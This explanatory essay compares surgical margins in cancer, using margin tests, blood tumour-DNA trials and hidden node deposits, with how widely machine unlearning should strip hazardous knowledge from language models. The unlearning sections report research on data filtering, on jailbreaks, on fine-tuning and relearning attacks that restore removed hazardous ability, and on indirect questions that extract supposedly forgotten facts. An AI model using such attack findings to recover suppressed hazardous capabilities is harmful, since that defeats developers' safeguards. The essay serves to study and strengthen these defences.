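Pathologists recognise cancer cells by their appearance and can easily miss a few among thousands of normal cells. Brennan, Mao and colleagues (1995), in *Molecular Assessment of Histopathological Staging in Squamous-Cell Carcinoma*, looked for the cancer's DNA instead. They chose 25 patients with head and neck cancer whose tumours carried a mutation in p53, a gene that normally restrains cell growth. All 25 had clean margins under the microscope. The researchers then tested each patient's margins for the mutation found in that patient's tumour.

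Thirteen of the 25 patients had the mutation in their margins. The cancer came back locally in five of those 13 and in none of the 12 whose margins were free of the mutation. Six of 28 lymph nodes that had looked clean also contained mutated cells.

Twelve patients are too few to show that a negative molecular test is safe to rely on. If their true risk of recurrence had been 20%, there would still have been about a 7% chance of seeing no recurrences. In *Molecular Diagnosis of Surgical Margins and Local Recurrence*, van Houten, Leemans and colleagues (2004) repeated the study with 76 patients. In this disease, 10–30% of patients relapse locally despite clean margins. Again, nobody with a negative molecular test had a local recurrence. Patients who tested positive had about seven times the risk of local or regional recurrence, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 56, so the size of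 the effect is very uncertain.

The positive results are harder to interpret. Eight of the 13 patients who tested positive in Brennan's study had not relapsed locally by publication. In a fifth of van Houten's cases, the mutated DNA was related to precursor lesions, patches of abnormal tissue that share the tumour's mutation but have not yet become cancer. Some of these patches later produce a tumour, so they matter to the patient, but they are not quite the same as cancer cells the surgeon left behind.

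### Tumour DNA in the blood

Even a very sensitive test of the surgical margin cannot find a tumour deposit in the liver. Scans can find one only once it has grown large enough to see. *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer* (Koo, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) puts the resolution of ordinary scans at 5–7 mm. Doctors have therefore turned to circulating tumour DNA, the fragments that dying tumour cells release into the bloodstream. Half of this DNA disappears every hour or two, so any found weeks after surgery probably comes from tumour cells still in the body.

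In the most common kind of test, a laboratory reads the removed tumour's DNA, picks out mutations that the patient's healthy cells lack, and searches the blood for those mutations. This narrow search avoids many false alarms. Ageing blood cells acquire mutations of their own, detectable in up to a fifth of people over 70, and a test for any cancer-related mutation could pick these up and wrongly indicate a tumour.

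The remaining difficulty is again sampling. Koo and colleagues estimate that a single microscopic deposit may supply 0.001–0.01% of the DNA fragments in the blood, or less. Suppose that a blood sample contains 10,000 copies of each stretch of DNA and that 0.001% come from the tumour. For any one mutation, the sample then contains an average of 0.1 tumour fragments, so a test that tracks only that mutation will miss the deposit about 90% of the time. With 16 mutations, the average rises to 1.6 fragments and the chance of missing the deposit falls to about 20%. Laboratories try to track more mutations for this reason, although these figures are idealised because real tests also lose fragments and make reading errors.

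### Using the blood test to decide on chemotherapy

The DYNAMIC trial, reported in *Circulating Tumor DNA Analysis Guiding Adjuvant Therapy in Stage II Colon Cancer* (Tie, Cohen et al., 2022), tested whether doctors could act on such results. It enrolled 455 Australian patients whose cancer had grown deep into or through the bowel wall but had not reached the lymph nodes. All had clean margins and no visible spread on a scan. Surgery alone cures more than 80% of such patients, and doctors are poor at identifying the rest.

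The investigators assigned 302 patients to treatment guided by the blood test and 153 to treatment guided by the usual risk factors. They took blood four and seven weeks after surgery. In the test-guided group, patients with a positive result at either date received chemotherapy, and those with two negative results did not. Overall, 15% of the test-guided group received chemotherapy, compared with 28% of the standard group. After two years, 93.5% of the test-guided group and 92.4% of the standard group were alive without recurrence. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.1 points worse to 6.2 points better with test-guided treatment. Its lower end was well within the 8.5-point loss the investigators had decided in advance to tolerate.

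The result held at five years, when recurrence-free survival was 88% in the test-guided group and 87% in the standard group (Tie, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Circulating tumor DNA analysis guiding adjuvant therapy in stage II colon cancer*). Doctors had roughly halved chemotherapy use without detectable harm. DYNAMIC is weaker evidence that chemotherapy helped the patients who tested positive, because nearly all of them received it. Only 14% of those treated had a recurrence within three years, compared with more than 80% of untreated positive patients in earlier studies, but those studies followed different patients.

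IMvigor011, a bladder cancer trial, did have an untreated comparison group, and it is the strongest recent evidence that finding residue can lengthen life. Patients had periodic blood tests after surgery, and those who tested positive received either atezolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, or a placebo. Patients could enter this part of the trial whether they tested positive straight after surgery or only later, according to Dana-Farber's *Blood Test Guides Post-Surgical Immunotherapy for Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer*. BJS Academy's *ctDNA-guided adjuvant atezolizumab in muscle-invasive bladder cancer* (2026) reports that 250 of 761 patients entered it. Thomas Powles and colleagues report in *ctDNA-Guided Adjuvant Atezolizumab in Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer* (2025) that median survival was 32.8 months with the drug and 21.1 months with placebo.

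Detection helps only if doctors have a treatment that works on what they find. In the DYNAMIC-III trial, doctors gave the blood test to patients whose colon cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and gave stronger chemotherapy to some of those who tested positive. Tie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Circulating tumor DNA-guided adjuvant therapy in locally advanced colon cancer* that the stronger treatment brought no benefit. After two years, 51% of these patients were alive without recurrence, compared with 61% of positive patients on standard treatment.

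### What a negative blood test is worth

In every trial that has followed patients with negative tests, some have relapsed. In CIRCULATE, a German and Austrian trial in early colon cancer, the investigators also measured the sensitivity of their test. CancerNetwork's *Chemo Guided by ctDNA Improves Outcomes in Stage II MSS Colon Cancer* (2026) gives the results.

| Trial | Patients with negative tests | Blood tests | Alive without disease |
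|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMIC, colon cancer without spread to nodes | 246, nearly all without chemotherapy | Two | 92.5% at 3 years |
| CIRCULATE, colon cancer without spread to nodes | 272, under observation only | One | 87% at 3 years |
| DYNAMIC-III, colon cancer with spread to nodes | 702, most with chemotherapy | One | 87% at 3 years |
| IMvigor011, bladder cancer | 357 | Repeated for a year | 95% at 1 year, 88% at 2 years |

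The remainder in each row includes people who died of other causes. The DYNAMIC investigators also counted recurrences separately, and 7% of patients who tested negative had one within three years. In *Dr Forde on ctDNA and MRD Testing in NSCLC*, the oncologist Forde (2026) doubts that current tests are good enough to guide lung cancer treatment after surgery, because some patients with negative results still relapse.

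The CIRCULATE test detected only 31% of the patients who later relapsed, so the figure of 87% offers limited reassurance. The test tracked a median of two mutations, and its designers had set a strict threshold to avoid unnecessary chemotherapy. Most patients who tested negative stayed well because most had no dangerous residue in the first place.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have surgery and 20% of them are left with disease that will cause a relapse. The test for this remaining disease has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

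- Of the 200 patients with residue, 100 test positive and 100 test negative.
- Of the 800 without residue, 40 test positive and 760 test negative.

Altogether 860 patients receive a negative result, and 100 of them have residue. Their risk is 100/860, or about 12%. In general, if p is the share of patients with residue, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

risk after a negative result = p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c ]

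The negative result has lowered the risk from 20% to 12%, which is useful but far from ruling out residual disease. Raising the specificity to 99% hardly changes the risk (11%), while raising the sensitivity to 90% brings it below 3%. With the sensitivity and specificity measured in CIRCULATE, 31% and 98%, it would be 15%. How much a negative result lowers the risk therefore depends mainly on the test's sensitivity. The same formula would apply to a relearning test on an AI model if the tester knew how often that test misses residue.

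The risk that remains after a negative test also depends on the starting risk. If 40% of the patients had residue, a negative result on the 50% test would leave a risk of 26%. The same effect appeared among patients with negative tests in DYNAMIC. After three years, 96.7% of those doctors would have classed as low-risk were alive without recurrence, compared with 85.1% of the high-risk patients.

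Tests are improving. 2 Minute Medicine's *WGS Oncodetect showed higher recurrence sensitivity than WES Oncodetect in colorectal cancer* (2026) reports the manufacturer's comparison of two versions of its blood test. Using one sample per patient, the newer version detected 72.2% of the patients who relapsed within two years, and the older version detected 42.2%. In the example above, at the same specificity, the risk after a negative result would be about 7% with the newer version and 13% with the older.

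Doctors can also repeat the test. Koo and colleagues report that sensitivity rises from about 60% with one sample to 85–95% with a series. Two tests with a sensitivity of 50% would together detect 75% of cases if their misses were independent, but the misses are often related. Deposits in the lung or the lining of the abdomen tend to release little DNA, so a test that misses one in week four may well miss it again in week seven. Part of the gain from later tests may also come from the deposit growing, in which case the doctor finds it sooner than a scan would but later than the first test was meant to.

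### Residue that never becomes disease

All these sensitivity figures are based on relapses, because nobody can search a living patient for every remaining cell. A patient whose residual disease stays harmless for life is therefore recorded as having had none. Pathologists can find such patients by going back to lymph nodes that once looked clean and cutting them more finely.

*Prognostic significance of occult lymph node metastases in breast cancer* reports that when pathologists do this in breast cancer, they find hidden deposits in 12–23% of women with apparently clean nodes. Researchers disagree about what the deposits mean. In the NSABP's B-32 trial, pathologists re-examined the sentinel nodes of 3,887 women. Sentinel nodes are the first to receive fluid draining from the tumour. The original examination was designed to find every deposit larger than 2 mm. In the second, pathologists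 made two deeper cuts, used a stain that marks tumour cells, and found hidden deposits in 15.9% of the women. The women's doctors did not learn the results, so the findings could not affect treatment.

Women with hidden deposits died at 1.4 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for other risk factors. The absolute difference was small, with 94.6% of them alive after five years compared with 95.8% of women without detectable deposits. Five years is a short follow-up for breast cancer, and drug treatment may have killed some of the deposits. Millis, Springall and colleagues (2002), in *Occult axillary lymph node metastases are of no prognostic significance*, followed 477 women for a median of 18.9 years and found no difference in survival between those with hidden deposits and the rest. Only 60 of the women had hidden deposits, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

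Surgeons also left cancerous nodes in place in the B-32 trial, which randomly assigned women with clean sentinel nodes either to removal of the other underarm nodes or to observation. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* reports that about 9.8% of women with cancer in their underarm nodes had a clean sentinel node (the false-negative rate). Yet ten years later, neither survival nor recurrence in the armpit differed significantly between the groups.

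A later trial, Z0011, enrolled women whose sentinel nodes did contain cancer. The ASCO Post's *No Value for Axillary Dissection in Patients with Breast Cancer* quotes an estimate that about 27% of those who had only the sentinel nodes removed still had cancer in the armpit. After ten years, 86.3% of the sentinel-only group were alive, compared with 83.6% of those who had the larger operation. All the women in the trial were due to have radiotherapy to the breast and drug treatment, so the trial does not show that the remaining cancer would have been harmless without treatment.

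Tumour DNA in the blood is a much worse sign than a hidden deposit in a node. In ALTAIR, a Japanese trial, patients had finished standard treatment for bowel cancer and had clear scans but positive blood tests. OncLive reports that only 14.5% of those given a placebo were free of disease two years later. One possible reason is that a blood test can detect only deposits with many dying cells, which are usually growing, whereas a stain can pick out a few cells in a node that may never multiply. Even so, in CIRCULATE 38% of the untreated patients with positive blood tests were alive and free of disease after three years, although that group had only 15 patients.

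## The case for removing adjacent knowledge as well

The surgeon's reason for taking a margin may also apply to adjacent knowledge, such as general virology when the target is the virology of biological weapons, because documents that look harmless may contain some of the hazardous material. Two other reasons have no close parallel in surgery. The hazardous data may have helped the model build a broader skill, which should then be removed too, and a model built for one job may not need knowledge outside that job.

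### Hazardous text in harmless documents

To assemble a forget set, a developer has to find the target material among what may be hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers (models that sort text into categories). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that accurate labels are expensive at this scale and that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise benign documents. Their test case was biology in Wikipedia, where each article had a single topic label. An article labelled as medicine could still teach a model some biology, so their stricter filter also dropped every article on medicine, chemistry or the environment.

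A model may need very little stray text to learn a capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They also point out that a classifier finds text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove whatever text improves the capability, some of which may be about something else. In their experiments, even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold so that it removed even faintly suspicious text, although the model then lost some general ability. Lowering the threshold is much like taking a surgical margin, because it compensates for an unclear boundary by removing more of what surrounds it.

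Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the developer finds only part of the target. They corrupted about 1% of an image classifier's training images in most of their tests. In one of these, they added a small white patch to some images and gave them all the same false label, so that the model learned to put anything with the patch in that class. They then retrained the model from scratch without the corrupted images that the developer was assumed to have found. The bad behaviour survived even when the developer had found 80% of them, because the other 20% were still in the retain set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not treat retraining as the gold standard in such cases.

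A white patch is probably much easier to learn from a few examples than weapons expertise is, so finding 80% of the hazardous documents might achieve more than finding 80% of the corrupted images did. Goel and colleagues found one unlearning method that removed the effect of the patch when the developer had identified only 10% of the corrupted images. It significantly lowered the model's overall accuracy, which fits the idea that a method removes unidentified target material by damaging some of what surrounds it. The same method failed completely in a second test, where the corruption was swapped labels between two classes.

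### What a wide filter takes with it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little when filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. Their strongest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. They drew the terms from papers on hazardous biology, but the list includes "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), which are also common in ordinary medical writing.

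On a test set, 44% of the documents the list flagged were target documents (its precision), and it flagged 98% of all target documents (its recall). If a filter with these figures removed 80 of every 1,000 documents, about 35 of those 80 would be target documents and about 45 would not.

- Target documents removed: 80 × 0.44, or about 35.
- Other documents removed: 80 − 35, or about 45.
- Target documents in the original 1,000: 35 / 0.98, or about 36, so the filter misses about one.

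A more careful filter, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 70%, would remove only 28 of the same 1,000 documents. Three of those would be harmless, but the filter would miss 11 target documents. The wide filter catches ten more target documents and removes 42 more harmless ones. If a model can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents, the wide filter may be the better choice.

In practice, the word list probably removed more harmless documents for each hazardous one than in this example. More than a third of the documents in the test set were target documents, and the share in ordinary web text must be far smaller, which lowers the precision. On the actual training data, O'Brien and colleagues found that the word list alone removed 8.4% of documents. When a classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept those it rated more likely harmless than hazardous, the filter removed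 only 0.9%. If the smaller figure is close to the true amount of target material, the word list removed about eight harmless documents for each hazardous one. The classifier will have missed some hazardous documents, so the true ratio may be lower.

### Skills that the forget set helped to build

Yoon and colleagues give a reason to remove more than the labelled facts, even if the developer has labelled every target document correctly, because an unlearned model must match the retrained reference. If the forget set helped to build a wider skill, which they call a derived capability, the reference will have less of that skill or none. The unlearned model must therefore lose it to the same extent.

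In Yoon and colleagues' example, a company used mathematical reasoning without permission. Suppose the model solves 70% of new problems, and a model retrained without the unauthorised data solves 55% (the numbers are invented). The unlearned model should then also solve about 55%. If it still solves 70%, it is still benefiting from the unauthorised data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this is often uncomfortable, because many forget sets are entangled with abilities that developers want to keep. But they hold that a method designed to preserve such an ability is not unlearning, even if it is useful.

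The same reasoning could apply to hazardous biology. Papers on making a virus more transmissible may also have taught a model much of what it knows about how viruses attach to cells. A model trained without those papers would know less about both subjects, and vaccine researchers might notice the difference. A surgeon would leave healthy tissue that certainly held no tumour cells, but this argument supports removing the general knowledge of viruses even if it contains nothing hazardous, because the model learned it from the forget set.

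The argument also limits how much to remove. In the mathematics example, a fall to 40% would be over-forgetting, because the reference model solves 55% of the problems. The reference model determines in principle how wide the margin should be, whereas surgeons had to find theirs by trial and error.

But someone must choose the forget set first. For weapons, Yoon and colleagues treat that choice as a policy decision and would not call the result unlearning. If documents in the retain set can also teach the skill, a developer who wants to remove it would have to move them to the forget set too, and would again face the problem of labels.

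### Models that know only their job

Stephen Casper, O'Brien's co-author, has argued that AI systems used where mistakes have serious consequences should have only the knowledge and abilities their jobs require. He calls such models safely scoped. A developer can work towards this with a blacklist of abilities to remove or a whitelist of abilities to keep. Because a whitelist keeps only the abilities users need, it also reduces the risk of unforeseen misuse and of failures that testers did not find before release.

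Casper does not want every model to be narrow, since many jobs need broad abilities. He is also strict about side effects when a developer uses a blacklist, and would expect a model that has lost its knowledge of bioterrorism to still pass a school-level biology exam. His proposal therefore supports removing a very wide margin of adjacent knowledge mainly for models with a narrow job.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, put the whitelist into practice. Their method needs no forget set. The developer supplies examples of what the model should keep, and training degrades everything else. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the quantity

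L(θ) = λ · L_forget(θ) + (1 − λ) · L_retain(θ)

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. L_retain is the average of −log p(x) over the examples to keep, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Lowering it makes those examples more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning. L_forget is the average of log p(x) over texts that the model itself generates, on the reasoning that a model's own output reflects what it knows. Lowering it makes those texts less probable. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

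L_forget = KL(p ‖ u) − T log V

Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far p is from u. T log V is constant, so training can lower L_forget only by pushing the model's predictions towards u. The retain term counteracts this inside the chosen domain. When a question produces nearly uniform predictions, the system returns a fixed refusal so the user doesn't see gibberish.

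Sasaki and colleagues applied the method to four small models, keeping either medicine or mathematics. They then asked the models harmful questions wrapped in 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, gave the following results when they kept medicine.

| Test | Original model | After Exclusive Unlearning |
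|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions, correct | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, first question set | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, second question set | 26.6% | 0.2% |
| MMLU, an exam across many subjects, correct | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| School mathematics problems, correct | 71.3% | 0.4% |

The model kept most of its medical knowledge and resisted nearly every attack, but it could no longer do school mathematics, and its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. With conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples and the same medical training, 42% of jailbreaks succeeded in both sets. This was a higher rate than the original model's, probably because medical fine-tuning by itself weakened the existing safeguards. The advantage over narrower methods was smaller on a model with three billion parameters, where Eraser, a method that trains on disguised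 versions of harmful questions, also brought jailbreak success below 1%.

Sasaki and colleagues base their explanation of the difference on how one of the smaller models represents each question internally. Conventional unlearning damages the region that holds plainly worded harmful questions. A jailbreak moves the question towards the region of everyday requests, which that damage does not reach. Exclusive Unlearning damages most of the everyday region too. This is probably the best evidence for a wide margin in a model that users can only prompt, because the extra width blocks a jailbreak route that a narrow margin leaves open.

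The method does much less against someone who can train the model. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models on just 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, attack success rose to about 40%. They conclude that the harmful abilities had been suppressed but were still in the weights. The method had taken away most of what the model could do outside medicine, so evidently even very broad unlearning can leave harmful abilities in the weights.

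Training a model on the chosen domain alone, as a way to avoid the problem, failed when Sasaki and colleagues tried it with random starting weights. The model never learned to produce usable language and scored close to zero, because the medical ability depended on general knowledge of language that the medical examples could not supply. The researchers recommend their method only for specialised models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, and consider it a poor fit for general assistants.

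### When the margin contains what the model is for

The main objection to a wide margin is that hazardous and beneficial work often draw on the same knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers who check software for weaknesses use much of what an attacker would use, and that the physics of civilian reactors overlaps with that of nuclear weapons. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says that removing all high-school chemistry to keep a model from producing dangerous chemical information would probably be too broad. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that unlearning such knowledge could seriously harm its beneficial uses, and that a model may rebuild the lost capability from what remains.

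Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured how much hazardous biology questions overlap with ordinary virology questions inside a model. They recorded the internal state of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, just before it answered each question, and reduced each state to a point on a two-dimensional map. The region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two may exaggerate the overlap, but the model's behaviour also suggested that the two overlap. After it was trained to refuse hazardous biology questions, it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues reduced this to 33 with a method that keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and teaches it when to refuse. The two kinds of question are therefore partly separable, but this result does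 not support removing both.

Scoping is of little help here, because a virologist's model needs the knowledge that a wide margin would remove. *Exclusive Unlearning* may not have tested the hardest case, even with its medical model. The harmful questions lay far from medicine in the model's internal representation, and many of the general questions it could still answer were about health or biology. A question about making a virus more dangerous might be close enough to medicine that the model could still answer it too. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove some of the medical knowledge that the model was built to provide.

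## The case for removing as little as possible

Other researchers think that good unlearning should leave adjacent knowledge alone. On this view, if a model loses ordinary virology along with weapons virology, the method was too crude to separate the two, and the extra loss does not provide a safety margin. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, by the team behind the MUDMAN method, says that unlearning should be "like a precise surgery rather than a lobotomy". The paper uses surgery only as a metaphor and does not discuss margins.

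### Why neighbouring knowledge suffers

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Training can do this by weakening the link between France and Paris, or by weakening what the model has learned about the word "capital". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes that would remove this fact from a small model with those that would remove other facts. The overlap was 84% for the capital of Spain and about 10% for the fact that water contains hydrogen. These figures describe only the direction of a first training step, but they suggest how unlearning a hazardous fact could damage the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

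The retrained reference can show which losses count as damage. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use the term collateral forgetting for losses outside the forget set that retraining would not have caused. They found in image classifiers that these losses are concentrated near the forget set. In the simplest case they analyse, a developer removes one example from a linear model by running its training in reverse. The extra error on a retained example is then roughly proportional to

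⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where x_q and x_f are the model's representations of the retained and the deleted example. The product is large when the two point in similar directions. If all representations have the same length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one suffers 16 times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.2. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models, whose answers to retained questions deteriorate more the closer those questions are to the forget set.

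This definition leaves room for removing the derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues want removed. If a retrained model would also know less virology, that loss does not count as collateral damage. The smallest change to the model is also not always the best one. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that deleting even a tiny share of the data can make a retrained model learn features that the original never had. They also removed 20% of an image model's training data and tested how well the resulting features worked on a new task, recognising flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3%, and eight unlearning methods scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. The best of the eight had barely changed the original features, which probably left the deleted information easy to recover. Keeping adjacent knowledge intact therefore does not prove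 that a method has unlearned well.

Developers usually try to repair collateral damage by training the model on the retain set. In Dolgova and Stich's analysis, this can restore performance on the retained training examples but not on other inputs close to the forget set. *RA²* (2026) gives an example from a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal response to the target material. The model could still name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but not when a term such as "biosecurity" came before the question. A general exam would not detect this damage because it asks such questions without the extra term.

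### Disruption masking

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid the damage in the first place. Their main technique, disruption masking, relies on gradients. A loss is a number that training tries to lower, and its gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. Disruption masking repeats four steps:

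1. Compute the retain gradient g_r on text that the model should still handle well, and average it with those from recent batches.
2. Compute the unlearning gradient g_u on the forget set, using a loss that falls as the model gets worse at that text.
3. Compare the two gradients weight by weight. Where their signs agree, keep g_u, and where they differ, replace it with zero.
4. Move each remaining weight a small step against g_u.

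Suppose that a model has three weights, with unlearning gradients of 2, −1 and 3 and retain gradients of 1, −2 and −4. For a small step of size α, the change in the retain loss is approximately

−α × (sum of g_r × g_u over the weights that move)

Without the mask, the sum is 2 + 2 − 12 = −8, so the retain loss rises by 8α. The mask blocks the third weight, so the sum becomes 4 and the retain loss falls by 4α. Every product the mask keeps is positive, so a small enough step cannot raise the retain loss. This guarantee covers only the kind of text in the retain set. In practice, the signs agree for about half of the weights.

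MUDMAN combines the mask with two other techniques. It keeps training a copy of the model on the forget set and computes g_u on that copy, because knowledge that has gone dormant in the main model may still be visible there. It also rescales g_u so that unlearning does not slow down. Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Python programming and hazardous biology from models with between 14 million and one billion parameters, and then retrained each model on the removed material. MUDMAN did 40% better than their adapted version of TAR, an earlier method designed to withstand such retraining, and most of the gain came from the mask.

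The absolute effect on knowledge of hazardous biology was modest. A commenter on the progress report called the WMDP results surprisingly weak. One of the researchers agreed, and attributed this to the method's remaining lack of selectivity and the small overlap between the biology texts and the test questions.

### Selective edits and relearning

Sondej and Yang later found that a mask on individual weights misses some of the damage, which tends to occur along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. In the French capital example, blocking entire rows and columns reduced the ratio of damage to intended forgetting from 33% to 5%. Their method, CIR, goes further and removes from each update the patterns common to many texts, leaving mainly what is specific to the target fact.

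Sondej and Yang also report a link between damage to the model and how easily forgetting is reversed. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded how much the model had forgotten of the hazardous facts when its retain loss had risen by 0.1%, then let unlearning continue. A fine-tuning attack usually reversed only the forgetting that came after that point. They think this happens because an attacker's biology texts contain the same general concepts that careless unlearning has damaged, so training on them repairs those concepts and the hazardous facts return too. If so, damage to adjacent knowledge is the easiest part of unlearning to undo. However, they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and it may differ for other models and data.

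Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, introduced a successor to CIR and compared it with other methods at equal damage, stopping each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. They then fine-tuned the models on related hazardous facts. In a model with eight billion parameters, RepSelect lowered the average probability of each token in the correct biology answers from 0.160 to 0.017, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.033. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction that survived fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times that of the best competitor, partly because the competitors achieved so little under such a strict limit. RepSelect was much less effective against tendencies, which don't rest on a short list of facts. For responses that encourage cruelty to animals, the surviving reduction was only about 13% per token.

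The evidence from other groups is more mixed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that CIR preserves more of the model's abilities and resists relearning better than the methods it builds on, though some of the knowledge still comes back. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weights that mattered more for the forget set than for the retain set. They then trained the models on harmless retain data and tested them on WMDP's questions about cyberattacks.

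| Model | Cyber score after unlearning | Cyber score after further training | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning, an older method | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Neither pruned model regained any of its lost score, whereas the RMU model regained most of its own. But the pruned model that forgot more also lost 12 points on MMLU, so its resistance could come from general damage as well as from precision. The older pruning method is better evidence for selective removal because it did little damage and its effect lasted, although it removed only about seven points of cyber knowledge.

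### Testing both sides of the boundary

A developer who wants to remove as little as possible needs to detect both over-forgetting and under-forgetting, in which the model still reveals the target facts when asked in another way. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a set of training and test questions called SUITE to measure both. Its four topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

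For each topic they listed 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each one. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, the questions are:

- **Direct:** how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- **Reverse:** which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- **Indirect:** how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen?

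The indirect question does not name the shuttle, so the model must infer which disaster it refers to. Peleg and colleagues use indirect questions only for testing. They also rewrite every question in 15 ways and count a fact as forgotten only if no version elicits it.

The retain questions come in 16 tiers, ordered by how close they are to the topic. The nearest tier for the Challenger disaster covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the Columbia disaster, other space missions and more distant subjects, and the last five tiers appear only in the test. Other retain questions check whether the model has learned to avoid certain wording. Some copy the form of a target question but ask about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others reuse a word from the topic, as in a question about the depth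 of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. General-knowledge questions from unrelated fields check whether the model has kept its broader abilities.

To see what this detail adds, Peleg and colleagues also built a simpler training set, modelled on an older benchmark. It contains only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5, so it doesn't train the model to keep other facts about the shuttle itself. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on each set and tested it with the full range of SUITE questions.

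| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions, older set | Facts revealed by any question, older set | Nearest-tier accuracy, older set | Facts revealed by any question, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
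| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

After training on the older set with three of the six methods, the model still revealed more than 90% of the facts when it was asked indirectly or in other ways. Direct questions alone would have suggested that all six methods worked well. Four methods also erased everything the model had known in the nearest tier, although it had known the answers to only 11 of the 25 questions there.

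### Too much and too little at once

RMU both removed too much and left the target facts recoverable. After training on the older set, the model could no longer answer any question about the shuttle's other flights and history, yet for each fact about the disaster, at least one form of question still drew it out. Peleg and colleagues found that the model reacted to every "Challenger" with a capital C but did not react to the word in lower case. It seems to have learned to fail whenever the name appears. That would explain why it lost the answers about the shuttle, and why indirect questions, which leave out the name, still drew out facts about the disaster.

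A developer who sees that a model has lost adjacent knowledge cannot conclude that the target knowledge is gone too. A surgical specimen can likewise have a wide rim of healthy tissue on one side and tumour at the inked edge on the other, and the extra width on the first side does not make up for cutting too close on the second.

Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. At the highest strength Peleg and colleagues tried, RMU reduced the model's MMLU score from 58% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing, yet 76% of the facts could still be extracted. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a fact counts as extracted if any one of dozens of phrasings succeeds, while MMLU scores are averages. The reverse questions are also lenient because the answer is always the topic itself, so a model that outputs "Challenger" whenever the prompt mentions a shuttle accident would get them all right.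 But direct and indirect questions alone still extracted 48% of the facts.

The same caution applies to NPO's figure of 96%. With the older training set, reverse questions revealed 92% of the facts, while direct and indirect questions together revealed 28%. When NPO used SUITE's training set, which includes reverse questions, those questions revealed none of the facts and the others revealed 12%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on a type of question that the older set left out.

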